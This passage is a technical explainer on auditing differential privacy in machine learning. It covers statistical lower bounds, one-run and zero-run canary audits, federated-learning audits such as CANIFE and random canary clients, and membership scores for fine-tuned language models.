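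At a delta of $10^{-6}$, the exact Gaussian curve converts a mu of 0.76 into an epsilon of about 3.6, more than three times the 1.10 that the direct formula gives for the same data. The direct formula uses the error rates at a single threshold, and a stricter threshold might give a higher epsilon. If the scores follow two bell curves 0.76 standard deviations apart, a threshold that only 0.1% of held-out canaries exceed would catch about 1% of the planted ones, and the direct formula would give 2.3. With 1,000 held-out canaries, 0.1% is a single canary, which is too few to measure that rate reliably. The mu formula instead infers the rest of the curve by assuming it is Gaussian. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, note that this shape approximates training with clipping and Gaussian noise well. For a mechanism with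 a different shape, the converted epsilon could be too high.

### Allowing for luck

Another 2,000 canaries would give slightly different counts, so 1.10 is a point estimate. To get a lower bound, the tester replaces each observed error rate with the highest true rate that is plausible given the counts. The Clopper-Pearson method calculates this limit from the binomial distribution. For 95% confidence overall, each limit allows a 2.5% chance that the true rate exceeds it. In the example, the limits are 12.0% for false positives and 72.8% for false negatives. The measured epsilon falls to $\ln(0.272/0.120)$, or 0.81, and mu falls to 0.57.

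The procedure for computing a 95% lower bound overshoots the true epsilon in at most 5% of audits. If the bound exceeds the formal epsilon, the guarantee has probably failed. If the bound is far below the formal epsilon, the model may still leak more than the bound indicates, because a stronger attack could raise it. A point estimate has no such error limit. An estimate of mu will exceed the formal value about half the time even when the implementation is correct, the formal bound is exact and the attack is as strong as possible.

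The Jeffreys interval, another common choice, is slightly narrower and gives 0.82 here. Its error rate is close to the stated level on average but can exceed it for some true rates, while the Clopper-Pearson error rate never does.

Both calculations assume that the tester chose the threshold without looking at these scores. Many published audits tried all thresholds and reported the highest bound. With so many candidates, one is likely to be too high by chance. Dorseuil and colleagues simulated 10,000 audits at each of several settings where they knew the true mu. When mu was 2 and each audit had 10,000 scores per side, the reported bound exceeded the true value in 19.4% of audits instead of the intended 5%. Collecting more scores increased the error rate.

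There are several valid alternatives. The tester can choose the threshold on one part of the scores and compute the bound on the rest, or rotate through five such splits and divide the permitted error among them. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among a list of thresholds fixed in advance. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers all thresholds at once by adding the same margin to every error rate, which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 scores. The example then gives the following results:

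| Choice of threshold | Method | Epsilon | Mu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Point estimate | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Fixed in advance | Jeffreys | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Fixed in advance | Clopper-Pearson | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Best of 20 fixed in advance | Clopper-Pearson with Bonferroni | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Best of all | DKW | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated an audit of an image classifier by Nasr and colleagues, in which the tester sees every training step. At a formal epsilon of 8, the uncorrected method gave 6.83 on average and the best valid method gave 5.38. At a formal epsilon of 1, the two methods gave 0.54 and 0.04. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are too cautious and overshoot far less often than the permitted 5%. The uncorrected figures are informative estimates, but they cannot show that an implementation breaks its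 guarantee. Testers must also choose a method before seeing the scores, because picking the highest of several valid bounds reintroduces the same bias.

*Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of user-level privacy, fixes the threshold on a separate calibration set and then computes Clopper-Pearson bounds on held-out data. Because it tests five canary users, it allows each a 1% error so that the total stays at 5%.

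### Why a perfect attack has a ceiling

Suppose an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials with the canary and 1,000 without. The true error rates could still be as high as 0.37% each, because a rate of 0.37% produces no errors in 1,000 trials about 2.5% of the time. The lower bound on epsilon is therefore $\ln(0.9963/0.0037)$, or 5.6, even if the model leaks everything. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives the same limit for 1,000 trials. The limit falls to 3.3 with 100 trials on each side, and the tester needs about 81,000 on each side to raise it to 10. An audit with too few trials therefore cannot detect a violation of a weak guarantee (one with a large epsilon), however good the attack is.

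The mu formula raises this ceiling considerably. The same 1,000 error-free trials on each side give a lower bound on mu of 5.4, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 39 at a delta of $10^{-6}$. This increase depends entirely on the Gaussian assumption, because the tester has no observations at the extreme error rates that such an epsilon describes.

### Training the model thousands of times

All these intervals treat the scores as independent. If the 1,000 planted canaries were used to train the same model, they affected the same parameters, so their scores may be correlated. In that case, 0.81 would be an estimate with an unknown margin of error.

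The classic audit avoids this problem by training a new model for every score. The tester fixes a dataset and a canary, then trains perhaps 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, drawing fresh noise each time. The lower bound is valid for any canary, though a canary that leaves little trace gives a low bound. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) explains that, with the best possible datasets and attack, the bound approaches the true epsilon as the number of runs grows. No other design discussed here achieves this for every algorithm.

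Training enough large language models to estimate the error rates precisely takes too much compute. The uncertainty in an error rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. Planting $K$ fixed canaries in each model's training data doesn't solve this, because the two datasets being compared then differ in all $K$ canaries, and the group privacy rule would allow an epsilon $K$ times as large.

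*Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (Pillutla, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of models needed by running many tests on each one. The method draws canaries at random from one distribution and compares models trained with $K$ canaries to models trained with $K-1$. The datasets differ in only one canary, but since all canaries are interchangeable, each model supplies $K$ test results. If the results were independent, $n$ models would be as informative as $nK$ models with one test each. They are correlated, so the method measures the correlation and widens the confidence interval to account for it. It needed up to 16 times fewer runs to audit a simple release with Gaussian noise. The lower bound is valid, but the tester still has to train many models.

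### One run and many coin flips

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reduced the number of training runs to one. The tester flips a fair coin for each of $m$ canaries, adds the canaries whose coins land heads to the training data, and trains the model once. The attack then scores all the canaries. The tester guesses "in" for a set number of the highest scores and "out" for a set number of the lowest, and abstains on the rest.

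The coin flips make the statistics work. Before seeing the model, the tester has a 50% chance of guessing any canary correctly. If delta is zero, DP limits the chance afterwards to $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. This limit holds even for someone who knows how all the other coins landed. Canaries may therefore influence one another's scores without making a high total of correct guesses more likely than this limit allows. For $r$ guesses, the number correct, $W$, satisfies

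$$\Pr[W \ge v] \le \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}\left(r,\ \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right) \ge v\right]$$

Suppose 80 of 100 guesses are correct. The point estimate is the epsilon at which the expected success rate would be 80%, which is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. To find the lower bound, the tester rules out values of epsilon that would make 80 or more correct guesses implausible. At an epsilon of 1.10, the maximum success rate is 75%. At that rate, 80 or more guesses would be correct about 15% of the time, so the tester cannot rule out 1.10. At an epsilon of 0.96, the maximum rate is 72.3% and the probability drops to 5%, so the 95% lower bound is 0.96. With 800 correct guesses out of 1,000, the estimate is still 1.39, but the lower bound rises to 1.25.

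Abstaining can raise the bound substantially. If the tester guesses only on the 20 canaries with the most extreme scores and gets all of them right, the bound is 1.82, almost twice the bound from 80 correct guesses out of 100. The number of guesses still limits the bound, even when all of them are correct. A hundred correct guesses out of a hundred give 3.5, and a thousand out of a thousand give 5.8.

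When delta is positive, the right-hand side of the inequality grows by at most $2m\delta$, and usually by much less. For 1,000 canaries and a delta of $10^{-5}$, the increase is at most 0.02, which is 40% of the permitted 5% error. This limit rises in proportion to the number of canaries, so planting more of them has a statistical drawback.

In their 2023 experiments, Steinke and colleagues trained an image classifier with a formal epsilon of 4 and measured an epsilon of 1.8 with access to all intermediate models. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%. However, they computed the bound for several numbers of guesses and reported the largest, so 1.8 is better read as an estimate than as a valid lower bound. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated these audits with valid methods, the bounds dropped by 34% at a formal epsilon of 1 and by 13% at 8. The one-run theorem gives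 a valid bound if the tester fixes the number of guesses beforehand or corrects for choosing it later.

### Getting more from the same guesses

One-run bounds often fall far short of the formal epsilon, partly because of how they convert guesses. The binomial limit is exact for randomised response, which reports each coin flip truthfully with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and reverses it otherwise. With Gaussian noise at the same epsilon, an attacker can guess correctly far less often. At a delta of $10^{-6}$, an epsilon of 3 corresponds to a mu of 0.65, and the best attacker guesses a fair coin correctly only 63% of the time. If the tester guesses on every canary, the binomial limit converts this success rate to an epsilon of at most 0.52, however many canaries there are. The mu formula would recover the full mu of 0.65, which corresponds to the epsilon of 3.

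Later audits therefore use f-DP, which replaces epsilon and delta with a curve, $f$. For every false positive rate, the curve gives the lowest false negative rate that any attacker can achieve. Gaussian DP is the special case in which mu determines the curve. Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a one-run audit for f-DP. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes its guessing game, in which the tester divides the canaries into sets, plants one canary from each set, and later guesses which one was planted. In the comparison by Dorseuil and colleagues at a formal epsilon of 8, the f-DP method gave a measured epsilon of 4.39 after correction, against about 3.1 for the original one-run method.

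The auditing library *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes this method because its other option, resampling the canaries to get a confidence interval, assumes that the canaries are independent. In a demonstration on synthetic data, it compares several numbers of guesses and two guessing strategies and reports the highest epsilon, 5.356. This is the selection problem again, so without a correction the figure is only an estimate.

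*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved how one-run audits handle abstention. A tester who keeps only the most confident guesses is selecting the extremes of a distribution, and the paper calculates how often those guesses should be right under a given $f$. Its bounds came close to the formal epsilon for Gaussian noise, including with random sampling. Neither of the earlier one-run methods achieved this, even under ideal conditions.

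*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses canary scores directly instead of converting them into guesses. The tester measures how far the noisy gradient points in a canary's direction at each training step and adds up these measurements over the run. The totals for planted and held-out canaries should form two bell curves. The method finds all pairs of curves compatible with the data at the chosen confidence and reports the smallest epsilon among them. At a formal epsilon of 8, it gave about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for the f-DP audit and 3.3 for the original one-run audit. It also works for DP-FTRL.

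This bound is valid only if a planted canary's gradient always reaches the full clipping norm and the other training data doesn't push in the canary's direction. A specially constructed gradient guarantees the first condition, but the evidence for the second is experimental. The tester also needs access to every training step, which someone with only the finished model doesn't have.

### When canaries interfere with one another

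Better statistics cannot make up for wrong guesses. Keinan and colleagues identify three reasons why even the best one-run attacker may miss a leak, and illustrate each with an algorithm that has no privacy guarantee at all:

- One algorithm publishes a single randomly chosen record. It exposes that person completely, but the tester learns nothing about the other canaries and does barely better than chance over many guesses.
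- Another publishes the entire dataset with a small probability and otherwise nothing. If that probability is 1%, the expected success rate is 50.5%, because a single run will probably miss the disaster.
- The last reveals only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knows all the coin flips but one can work out the missing one. The tester, who knows none of them, can only guess at random.

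The last problem, interference, remains a major obstacle in training with clipping and noise. DP protects each person even against an attacker who knows everybody else's data, but a one-run tester has to find each canary's trace among the unknown effects of all the others. The resulting lower bound on epsilon is valid but may be much too low. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares the canaries to bits sent through a noisy channel. In its analysis, one run is enough only if the algorithm draws enough independent noise and the tester can plant enough canaries.

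Interference is strongest between similar canaries. If two canaries push the parameters in the same direction, adding one changes the other's score, whether or not the other was in training. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil et al., 2026) therefore searches for canaries that strongly affect their own scores but barely affect each other's. On image classifiers, these canaries gave higher leakage estimates than earlier designs and took up to 100 times less computation to make, but the bounds still varied widely between runs under DP training. In federated learning, testers can also plant random canary clients, whose updates hardly overlap.

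Liu and Xiong point out that ranking all canaries and guessing "in" for the top scores adds another dependency, because each guess then depends on how the other canaries scored. They instead make unrelated synthetic canaries and compare each one's score only with that of an alternative version of the same canary. Using only the finished model's outputs, their one-run audit matched results that had previously taken thousands of runs, for both images and text. That version trains on a dataset built for the audit, so it tests the training code rather than the leakage of any real user's text.

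### Auditing a model that already exists

An outsider usually cannot add anything to a company's training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only a finished model, some texts known to have been in its training data, and some known not to have been.

Members and non-members were not assigned by coin flip, so an attacker may be able to tell them apart without using the model. Suppose the known members are books from before 2020, the non-members are books from after 2023, and the model under test ignores its training data, so its true epsilon is zero. An attacker who looks only at the books' vocabulary might still sort 90% of them correctly. The one-run estimate would then be $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2, entirely because of how the books were chosen.

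To correct for this, Cebere and colleagues estimate a propensity score for each text, the probability that it is a member judging by the text alone, and offer two ways of using it. The global correction treats the difference between the two collections as a separate private release and removes its contribution from the total. In the Gaussian case, where the squares of mu add up, a total mu of 1.0 and a contribution of 0.8 from the choice of texts would leave 0.6 for the model. The global correction can be overcautious when the collections differ a lot. The second correction gives tighter bounds by discounting, text by text, guesses that the propensity score already makes easy.

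Cebere and colleagues tested the method on the language model GPT-2-small, with Wikipedia passages as members and machine-generated text as non-members. They obtained lower bounds above zero, and their conclusions held for several ways of estimating the propensity score.

Such a bound is valid only if the texts and their membership labels are independent draws from fixed distributions, the two collections overlap enough to be compared, and the propensity scores are accurate. The tester can only partly check these conditions. The method includes the statistical uncertainty of the scores in the bound and rejects propensity models that fail a test. But if the propensity model misses a difference that the attack exploits, the audit will count that difference as leakage, and the result is only an estimate that may be too high. A developer can avoid this problem by randomly setting aside some texts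 before training. The members and non-members then come from the same distribution, and the one-run analysis applies without correction.

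## Planting artificial users in a federated training run

A company that trains a keyboard model on phones cannot easily run the audits described so far. It has no access to the users' text, so it cannot set some of it aside. Training takes days or weeks and uses people's phones, so the company cannot repeat the run a thousand times. But it can add clients of its own, and two audits do this. *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) plants one client whose data an optimiser has made as conspicuous as possible. Andrew and colleagues plant a thousand clients that have no data and send random numbers instead. The canary in both audits is a whole client, so they measure leakage at the user level.

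### Crafting text that no other update resembles

The attacker in CANIFE is a phone owner who can put any text on the phone but cannot tamper with the program that computes the update. This restriction matches systems that run training in a protected part of the phone. The server is honest, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) gives it only the noisy sum of the phones' updates in each round. The attacker knows the current model because every participating phone receives it, and has some public text similar to what other users type.

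The canary is easiest to detect if its update points in a direction that no other update shares. To compare two updates, multiply their values parameter by parameter and add up the results. This sum is the dot product, and two updates are orthogonal if it is zero. The attacker divides the public text among simulated clients, computes their clipped updates $u_i$, and then searches for a canary text $z$ that minimises

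$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \sum_i \langle u_i,\, g(z)\rangle^2 + \max\big(C - \lVert g(z)\rVert,\ 0\big)^2$$

Here $g(z)$ is the canary's gradient, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The first term is small when the canary's gradient is orthogonal to all the simulated updates. The second term penalises a gradient shorter than the clipping norm $C$, because a short update would be harder to detect in the noise.

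For an image, the optimiser can lower this loss by adjusting each pixel slightly. Text can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between two letters, so Maddock and colleagues optimise a probability for every possible character at every position. The resulting canaries are mostly gibberish. One for a model trained on Shakespeare's plays consists largely of commas and stray capitals. On a laptop, 2,500 optimisation steps took under three minutes for a small text model and about ten for a larger image model.

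After the round, the attacker takes the dot product of the noisy sum and the canary's own update. Suppose the clipping norm is 1 and the canary's update is orthogonal to every other client's. The other clients then contribute nothing to this score, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise multiplier. The curve is centred on 0 without the canary and on 1 with it. The centres are $1/\sigma$ standard deviations apart, which is exactly the mu of a single Gaussian release. Such a canary would therefore leak as much as the formal bound for one round allows.

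Maddock and colleagues tested canaries in an easy case. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, with one photo per client and 64 clients per round. When they added no noise, the canaries' scores had a standard deviation of 0.006, so the other clients barely disturbed them. With a noise multiplier of 0.423, the standard deviation was 0.478, only slightly more than the noise alone would cause. The scores became less precise as more clients joined each round.

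### From one round to the whole run

A single score gives no error rates, so the tester pauses training and runs 100 mock rounds. The model stays frozen, the clients differ each time, and the canary joins with a probability of one half. The tester discards the updates afterwards, so the audit does not affect the finished model. From the 100 scores, the tester calculates the false positive and false negative rates, then uses them to calculate a measured epsilon for one round.

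To estimate a total epsilon for the whole run, CANIFE first converts this epsilon into a noise multiplier. Suppose the mock rounds at round 500 give an epsilon of 0.92 at a delta of 0.01. On the exact Gaussian curve, a single release with a noise multiplier of 2 has that epsilon. CANIFE then treats the following rounds as if the server had used a noise multiplier of 2, regardless of the actual value, until the next set of mock rounds gives a new estimate. Standard composition, with amplification by sampling, combines these multipliers into a total epsilon.

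With 100 mock rounds, the epsilon this procedure measures for one round cannot exceed 3.89 unless the attack makes no mistakes, in which case the formula returns infinity. In the CIFAR-10 test, the true epsilon for one round was about 7.6 at the same delta, nearly twice that limit. Maddock and colleagues also ran the audit on a Shakespeare model trained without any noise, and the estimates stayed at the limit throughout. On the exact Gaussian curve, 3.89 corresponds to a noise multiplier of roughly 0.7, so a model trained without noise would appear to have been trained with a moderate amount.

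### A bound of 50 and a measurement of 6

Maddock and colleagues audited three simulated federated training runs. Two used text and one used photos:

| Dataset | Task | Users | Parameters | Clients per round | Rounds | Mock rounds after every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent140 | Judge whether a tweet is positive or negative | 59,214 | 272,102 | 100 | 8,895 | 100 rounds |
| Shakespeare | Predict the next character in a play | 1,016 | 819,920 | 60 | 510 | 8 rounds |
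| CelebA | Sort photos of faces into two classes | 8,408 | 11,177,538 | 100 | 2,550 | 40 rounds |

In each case, the noise was set to give a formal epsilon of 50 for the whole run. The measured epsilon for a single round was four to five times lower than the formal one. On Sent140, the measured epsilon started low, rose during the first pass through the users and then stayed almost constant. Attacks work poorly on an untrained model and become more accurate as the model does. For the complete CelebA run, the measured epsilon was about 6, compared with the bound of 50.

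That 6 is an estimate, and some of its errors lower it. The canary is orthogonal to the simulated clients rather than the real ones, and the ceiling on each round excludes any leakage above 3.89. Other choices raise it. The tester picks the threshold that gives the highest epsilon, which can inflate results, and builds the simulated clients from the dataset's own test users, who resemble the real clients more closely than public text would. The totals of 50 and 6 both rely on secret random sampling, which a server that trains on phones cannot provide, and would be higher without it.

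The main practical obstacle is the number of mock rounds. Auditing Sent140 took about 9,000, as many as the training itself, and auditing Shakespeare took 6,400 for a training run of 510 rounds. Maddock and colleagues suggest letting the model change during the audit and using a new canary in each round, since their measurements were stable after the first pass. The server would compute the attack scores but leave the canary out of the actual update.

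### Why random directions are nearly orthogonal

Andrew and colleagues use random canaries instead of searching for orthogonal ones, because in a model with enough parameters, a random direction is almost orthogonal to any direction chosen independently of it.

To see why, take a random arrow $c$ of length 1 in a space with $d$ dimensions, and a fixed direction. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. If we rotate the space so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of $c$. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square is $1/d$ on average. The cosine is zero on average, since positive and negative values are equally likely, so its variance is the average of its square, $1/d$.

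In three dimensions, this gives a typical cosine of 0.58, far from the 0 of orthogonal vectors. In a model with 4.1 million parameters, it gives 0.0005, an angle of about 89.97 degrees. A thousand random canaries are therefore nearly orthogonal to the real updates and to one another, without anyone having to see a real update.

The shape of the distribution is also known. The probability density of a cosine $t$ is proportional to

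$$(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

If we write $t = s/\sqrt{d}$ and let $d$ grow, this approaches $e^{-s^2/2}$, the standard bell curve. For large models, the cosine between a trained model and a canary that was never in training therefore follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$ ($\mathcal{N}(0, 1/d)$). Andrew and colleagues drew a million cosines with $d$ at only 1,000, and a sensitive statistical test did not distinguish them from normal samples. The tester thus knows how held-out canaries would score without holding any out or training a second model.

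Planted canaries score higher. Suppose the server adds up the clipped updates of one round, including the canaries, and then adds noise. In a large model, the noise makes up most of the length of the result. The cosine between this result and canary $i$, multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$, is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma} + z_i$$

where $z_i$ is a random draw from the standard bell curve. Without the canary, only $z_i$ would remain. The planted and unplanted scores are therefore two bell curves $1/\sigma$ apart, and the tester recovers the true mu from a single release. Andrew and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate approaches the true epsilon as the number of parameters grows, provided that the canaries also grow in number but remain few compared with the parameters, and that the real updates do not add up to something too long. In simulations with a million parameters and 1,000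 canaries, the estimates averaged 10.0 for a true epsilon of 10 and 0.99 for a true epsilon of 1, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.14.

### Canary clients in a full training run

The same idea works for a whole training run. Each canary client draws one random direction at the start. Whenever the server selects it, the client sends that direction, scaled to the full clipping norm. After training, the tester computes the cosine between each canary's direction and the final model, fits a bell curve to the results, and calculates epsilon by comparing this curve with $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/d)$.

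An attacker who sees every round's update can do better by looking for the round in which the canary took part. The score is then the highest cosine between the canary and any single update. For a canary that did not take part, the distribution of this maximum depends on how training went, so the formula no longer applies. The tester therefore needs an additional set of canaries that never join, and fits a normal distribution to the scores of each set.

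Neither version requires clients to participate in a particular pattern. Canary clients only have to join in the same way as real clients, which a company could arrange by replacing the updates of a small fraction of its real clients. If some feature of the live system makes clients easier to trace, the canaries' cosines also rise. CANIFE would not detect this effect because its total comes from a composition formula with fixed assumptions about sampling and noise.

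### 1,000 canaries among 341,000 Stack Overflow users

Andrew and colleagues tested the method on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads text one word at a time, with 4.1 million parameters to predict the next word. Training took 2,048 rounds with 167 clients in each, so each of the 341,000 clients took part exactly once. They planted 1,000 canary clients. For the attacker who sees all updates, they also scored another 1,000 canary clients that never joined the training. Delta was about $8 \times 10^{-7}$.

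| Noise multiplier | Formal bound | Estimate, all updates | 95% lower bound, all updates | Estimate, final model | 95% lower bound, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | None | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The formal guarantees here are much weaker than those of the keyboard models described earlier, which have an epsilon of around 9. An epsilon bound of 300 allows practically any attack to succeed, and an attacker who saw all the updates could easily identify the planted canaries. With only the final model, however, the estimated epsilon was 1.97. Ignoring delta, an attacker limited to that epsilon who was 10% sure of a guess could become at most 44% sure.

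A rough calculation accounts for most of this drop. A canary adds its direction to the model once, while the noise from 2,048 rounds builds up to about 45 times the noise of a single round. At a noise multiplier of 0.0496, mu is about 20 for someone who knows which round the canary joined. For someone who sees only the final model, mu is 0.45, which corresponds to an epsilon of 2.0 at this delta. The same calculation gives epsilons of 0.95 and 0.38 for the lower two rows, somewhat below the estimated 1.18 and 0.57.

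With the most noise, the estimate was only 2.69 even for the attacker who saw everything, compared with a bound of 30. The bound assumes that the attacker knows the target's round, but the attack has to search all 2,048 rounds. With this much noise, the highest cosine may come from a round that the canary did not join.

The noise also made the model worse, while the canaries had almost no effect on it:

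| Formal bound | Noise multiplier | Correct next words | Percentage points lost to noise | Further points lost to 1,000 canary clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 194 | 0.064 | 24.0% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 93.8 | 0.102 | 23.1% | 2.2 | 0 |
| 40.2 | 0.184 | 21.5% | 3.8 | 0 |
| 28.9 | 0.234 | 20.6% | 4.7 | 0.1 |

Adding enough noise to reach a formal bound of about 29 caused a drop of 4.7 percentage points. But the first small amount of noise caused a drop of at most 1.3 points and more than halved the estimate for the final model. These drops are specific to rounds with 167 clients. A live system with thousands of clients per round could use the same noise multiplier with a much smaller drop.

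A second experiment used EMNIST, a collection of 814,000 handwritten characters from 3,383 people. The model had 1.2 million parameters and was trained for five passes over all the users. At a formal bound of 33.8, the estimate was 17.9 from all updates and 1.20 from the final model. At a bound of 12.0, the estimates were 1.50 and 0.74. Without noise, the estimate from the final model was 5.72.

Planting so many canaries in one run could distort their scores. Andrew and colleagues checked this on the Stack Overflow data by comparing one run of 1,000 canaries with ten runs of 100 each. They repeated the comparison 50 times at two noise levels, and the estimates from the two setups had very similar distributions. The interference that weakens other one-run audits therefore seems to matter little for random directions in a model of this size.

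### How an estimate can exceed the bound

In the second row of the results, the estimate of 382 is higher than the formal bound of 300. This does not mean that the proof is wrong, because 382 is only a point estimate from two fitted bell curves. An epsilon that large depends on outcomes too rare for any experiment to observe. Their probabilities have to be calculated from the fitted curves, and small errors in the curves' shape have large effects on the estimate.

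One such error probably comes from using the highest cosine as the score. If the cosines of a canary that never joined training vary independently from round to round, the highest of 2,048 lies about 3.4 standard deviations above the centre, and this maximum varies by only about a third of a standard deviation. A bell curve fitted to such maxima falls off too quickly at the high end, so it makes very high scores look far less likely without the canary than they are. A planted canary with a high score then looks like stronger evidence than it is, and epsilon comes out too high.

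The 95% lower bound for the same run, which does not depend on fitted curves, is 6.24. That is the highest value 1,000 canaries can give, so it could not reveal a violation of a bound of 300. The estimates are better suited to comparing training set-ups.

### Clients that return

In the main experiment, each client took part once. Phones in a live system may take part more than once, so Andrew and colleagues repeated the test with canaries that joined one, two, four or eight times at regular intervals. The estimate for the final model rose sharply with the number of appearances at every noise level, on both Stack Overflow and EMNIST. With no noise, the scores of planted canaries moved further from those of unplanted ones as appearances increased. With the most noise, the two sets of scores still overlapped considerably after several appearances.

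The rise is steep because the canary sends the same direction each time, so eight appearances leave eight times the trace in the final model while the accumulated noise stays the same. The formal mu grows only with the square root of the number of appearances, which is a factor of 2.8 for eight appearances, so the gap between the measurement and the bound narrows as clients return more often. The experiment represents an unfavourable case, because a real user's updates would not all point in exactly the same direction. It supports the limits that live systems place on how often a phone may join, and developers can use it to compare such limits when no exact formula exists for the final model.

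### What a low estimate rules out

Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimate is not a formal bound on the worst-case leakage. A low value is evidence that an attacker using this particular attack would struggle to tell whether someone took part. That evidence applies to other attackers only if the attack is close to the best possible, which nobody has proved for the final model. There is indirect evidence that it is, because estimates made with the same kind of canary are close to the formal bound when the attacker sees all the updates and there is little noise. Andrew and colleagues invite others to look for a successful attack on a training procedure that appears safe by their method. They compare this to how cryptographers come to trust a hash function, a scrambling procedure that no one has proved secure but experts have failed to break for years.

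The two audits can give very different estimates for the same model. Andrew and colleagues compared them on a small clothing-image classifier, under the sampling conditions that CANIFE assumes. The formal upper bound was 34.5. Over 50 runs, CANIFE gave an average of 0.88 and the random canaries gave 6.8. A separate attack with random canaries gave a lower bound of 1.82, so CANIFE's figure understates what this training procedure can leak. The random canaries' estimate may still be too high, since the true value could lie anywhere between 1.82 and 34.5.

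The two methods disagree partly because they assume different attackers. CANIFE's canary must be a piece of data whose update the normal training program computes. The random canary replaces the update itself, which a phone owner could do only by breaking into that program. A company that trusts the protection on its phones might therefore consider CANIFE's attacker more realistic, but CANIFE's ceiling and optimisation errors would still make its figure too low.

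### Later audits and correlated noise

No audit from 2025 or 2026 has replaced these two for models trained on client updates. In a January 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues list 21 key auditing papers, and only these two deal with user-level guarantees in federated learning. The survey rates both as efficient because each needs only one training run. It doesn't rate either as tight, because their results can fall well short of the formal bound. It also doesn't rate either as end-to-end, because the tester has to intervene in training instead of just supplying data and examining the output.

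The most important gap is correlated noise, which Google's keyboard models use. The low estimates for the final Stack Overflow model depend on independent noise accumulating over 2,048 rounds. With correlated noise, as in the earlier example based on Pillutla and colleagues, the final model contains at most 6.7 times the noise of one round, instead of 45 times, for the same formal guarantee. Repeating the rough calculation with 6.7 raises the final model's epsilon from 2 to about 18 at a formal bound of 300. Withholding the intermediate models may therefore protect users less when developers use correlated noise than it did in the Stack Overflow experiment.

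Agrawal and colleagues have since built an audit that accounts for the correlations. In the tree version of DP-FTRL with 128 rounds, each canary affects eight nodes, and each node has independent noise. Their tester reconstructs these noisy nodes from the released models and adds up the eight that contain the canary. In this sum, the canary's contribution grows eightfold, while the noise grows only by the square root of eight. Under ideal conditions, the score then has exactly the formal mu. The highest cosine over all rounds uses only one version of the model at a time and does not account for how the noise in different versions is related. In their comparison, the new audit recovered more of the formal epsilon than the method of Andrew and colleagues, both for the tree and for a matrix-factorisation method.

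Those experiments trained an image classifier on data held in one place, with 5,000 canaries that each changed a single parameter. The tester also has to see every release and know the round in which each canary joined. The audit could probably be adapted to canary clients, since they can also send any update, but it would then measure leakage to an attacker who has all the intermediate models, rather than leakage from the finished keyboard model alone.

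*Canaries in the Bank*, the user-level audit from Meta, plants artificial users in a different kind of federated system, Private Evolution. The server sends phones a list of synthetic texts instead of training a model on people's text. Each phone votes for the synthetic texts most similar to its own, and the server adds noise to the vote counts before producing new texts from the winners. The tester adds a canary user and, in the stronger attacks, replaces 64 of the 8,192 candidate texts with probes meant to attract that user's votes. Each test used a million simulated rounds with the canary and a million without.

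At a formal epsilon of 1.695, canary users with real restaurant reviews or tweets gave lower bounds on epsilon between about 0.25 and 0.68, while canary users with random strings gave lower bounds of up to 1.11. The random strings resemble nothing that other users write, so few other votes fall on the probes and the canary's own votes are easier to detect. Random canary clients are also easier to detect in a system that trains on updates. They therefore test the training procedure rigorously, but they are a poor guide to how visible a typical user would be.

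## Membership tests on fine-tuned language models

Developers usually adapt a large language model by fine-tuning it, which means taking a model trained on public text and training it further on a smaller private collection, often in a data centre. Testers plant texts in that collection and look for traces of them in the finished model, because there are no client updates to replace with random numbers, as Andrew and colleagues did with their canary clients.

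### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, give each text $c$ the score

$$s(c) = \log P_{\text{tuned}}(c) - \log P_{\text{original}}(c)$$

where $P_{\text{tuned}}(c)$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the text and $P_{\text{original}}(c)$ is its probability under the original model. Fine-tuning tries to raise the first term for every training text. The second term corrects for texts that any model finds easy to predict.

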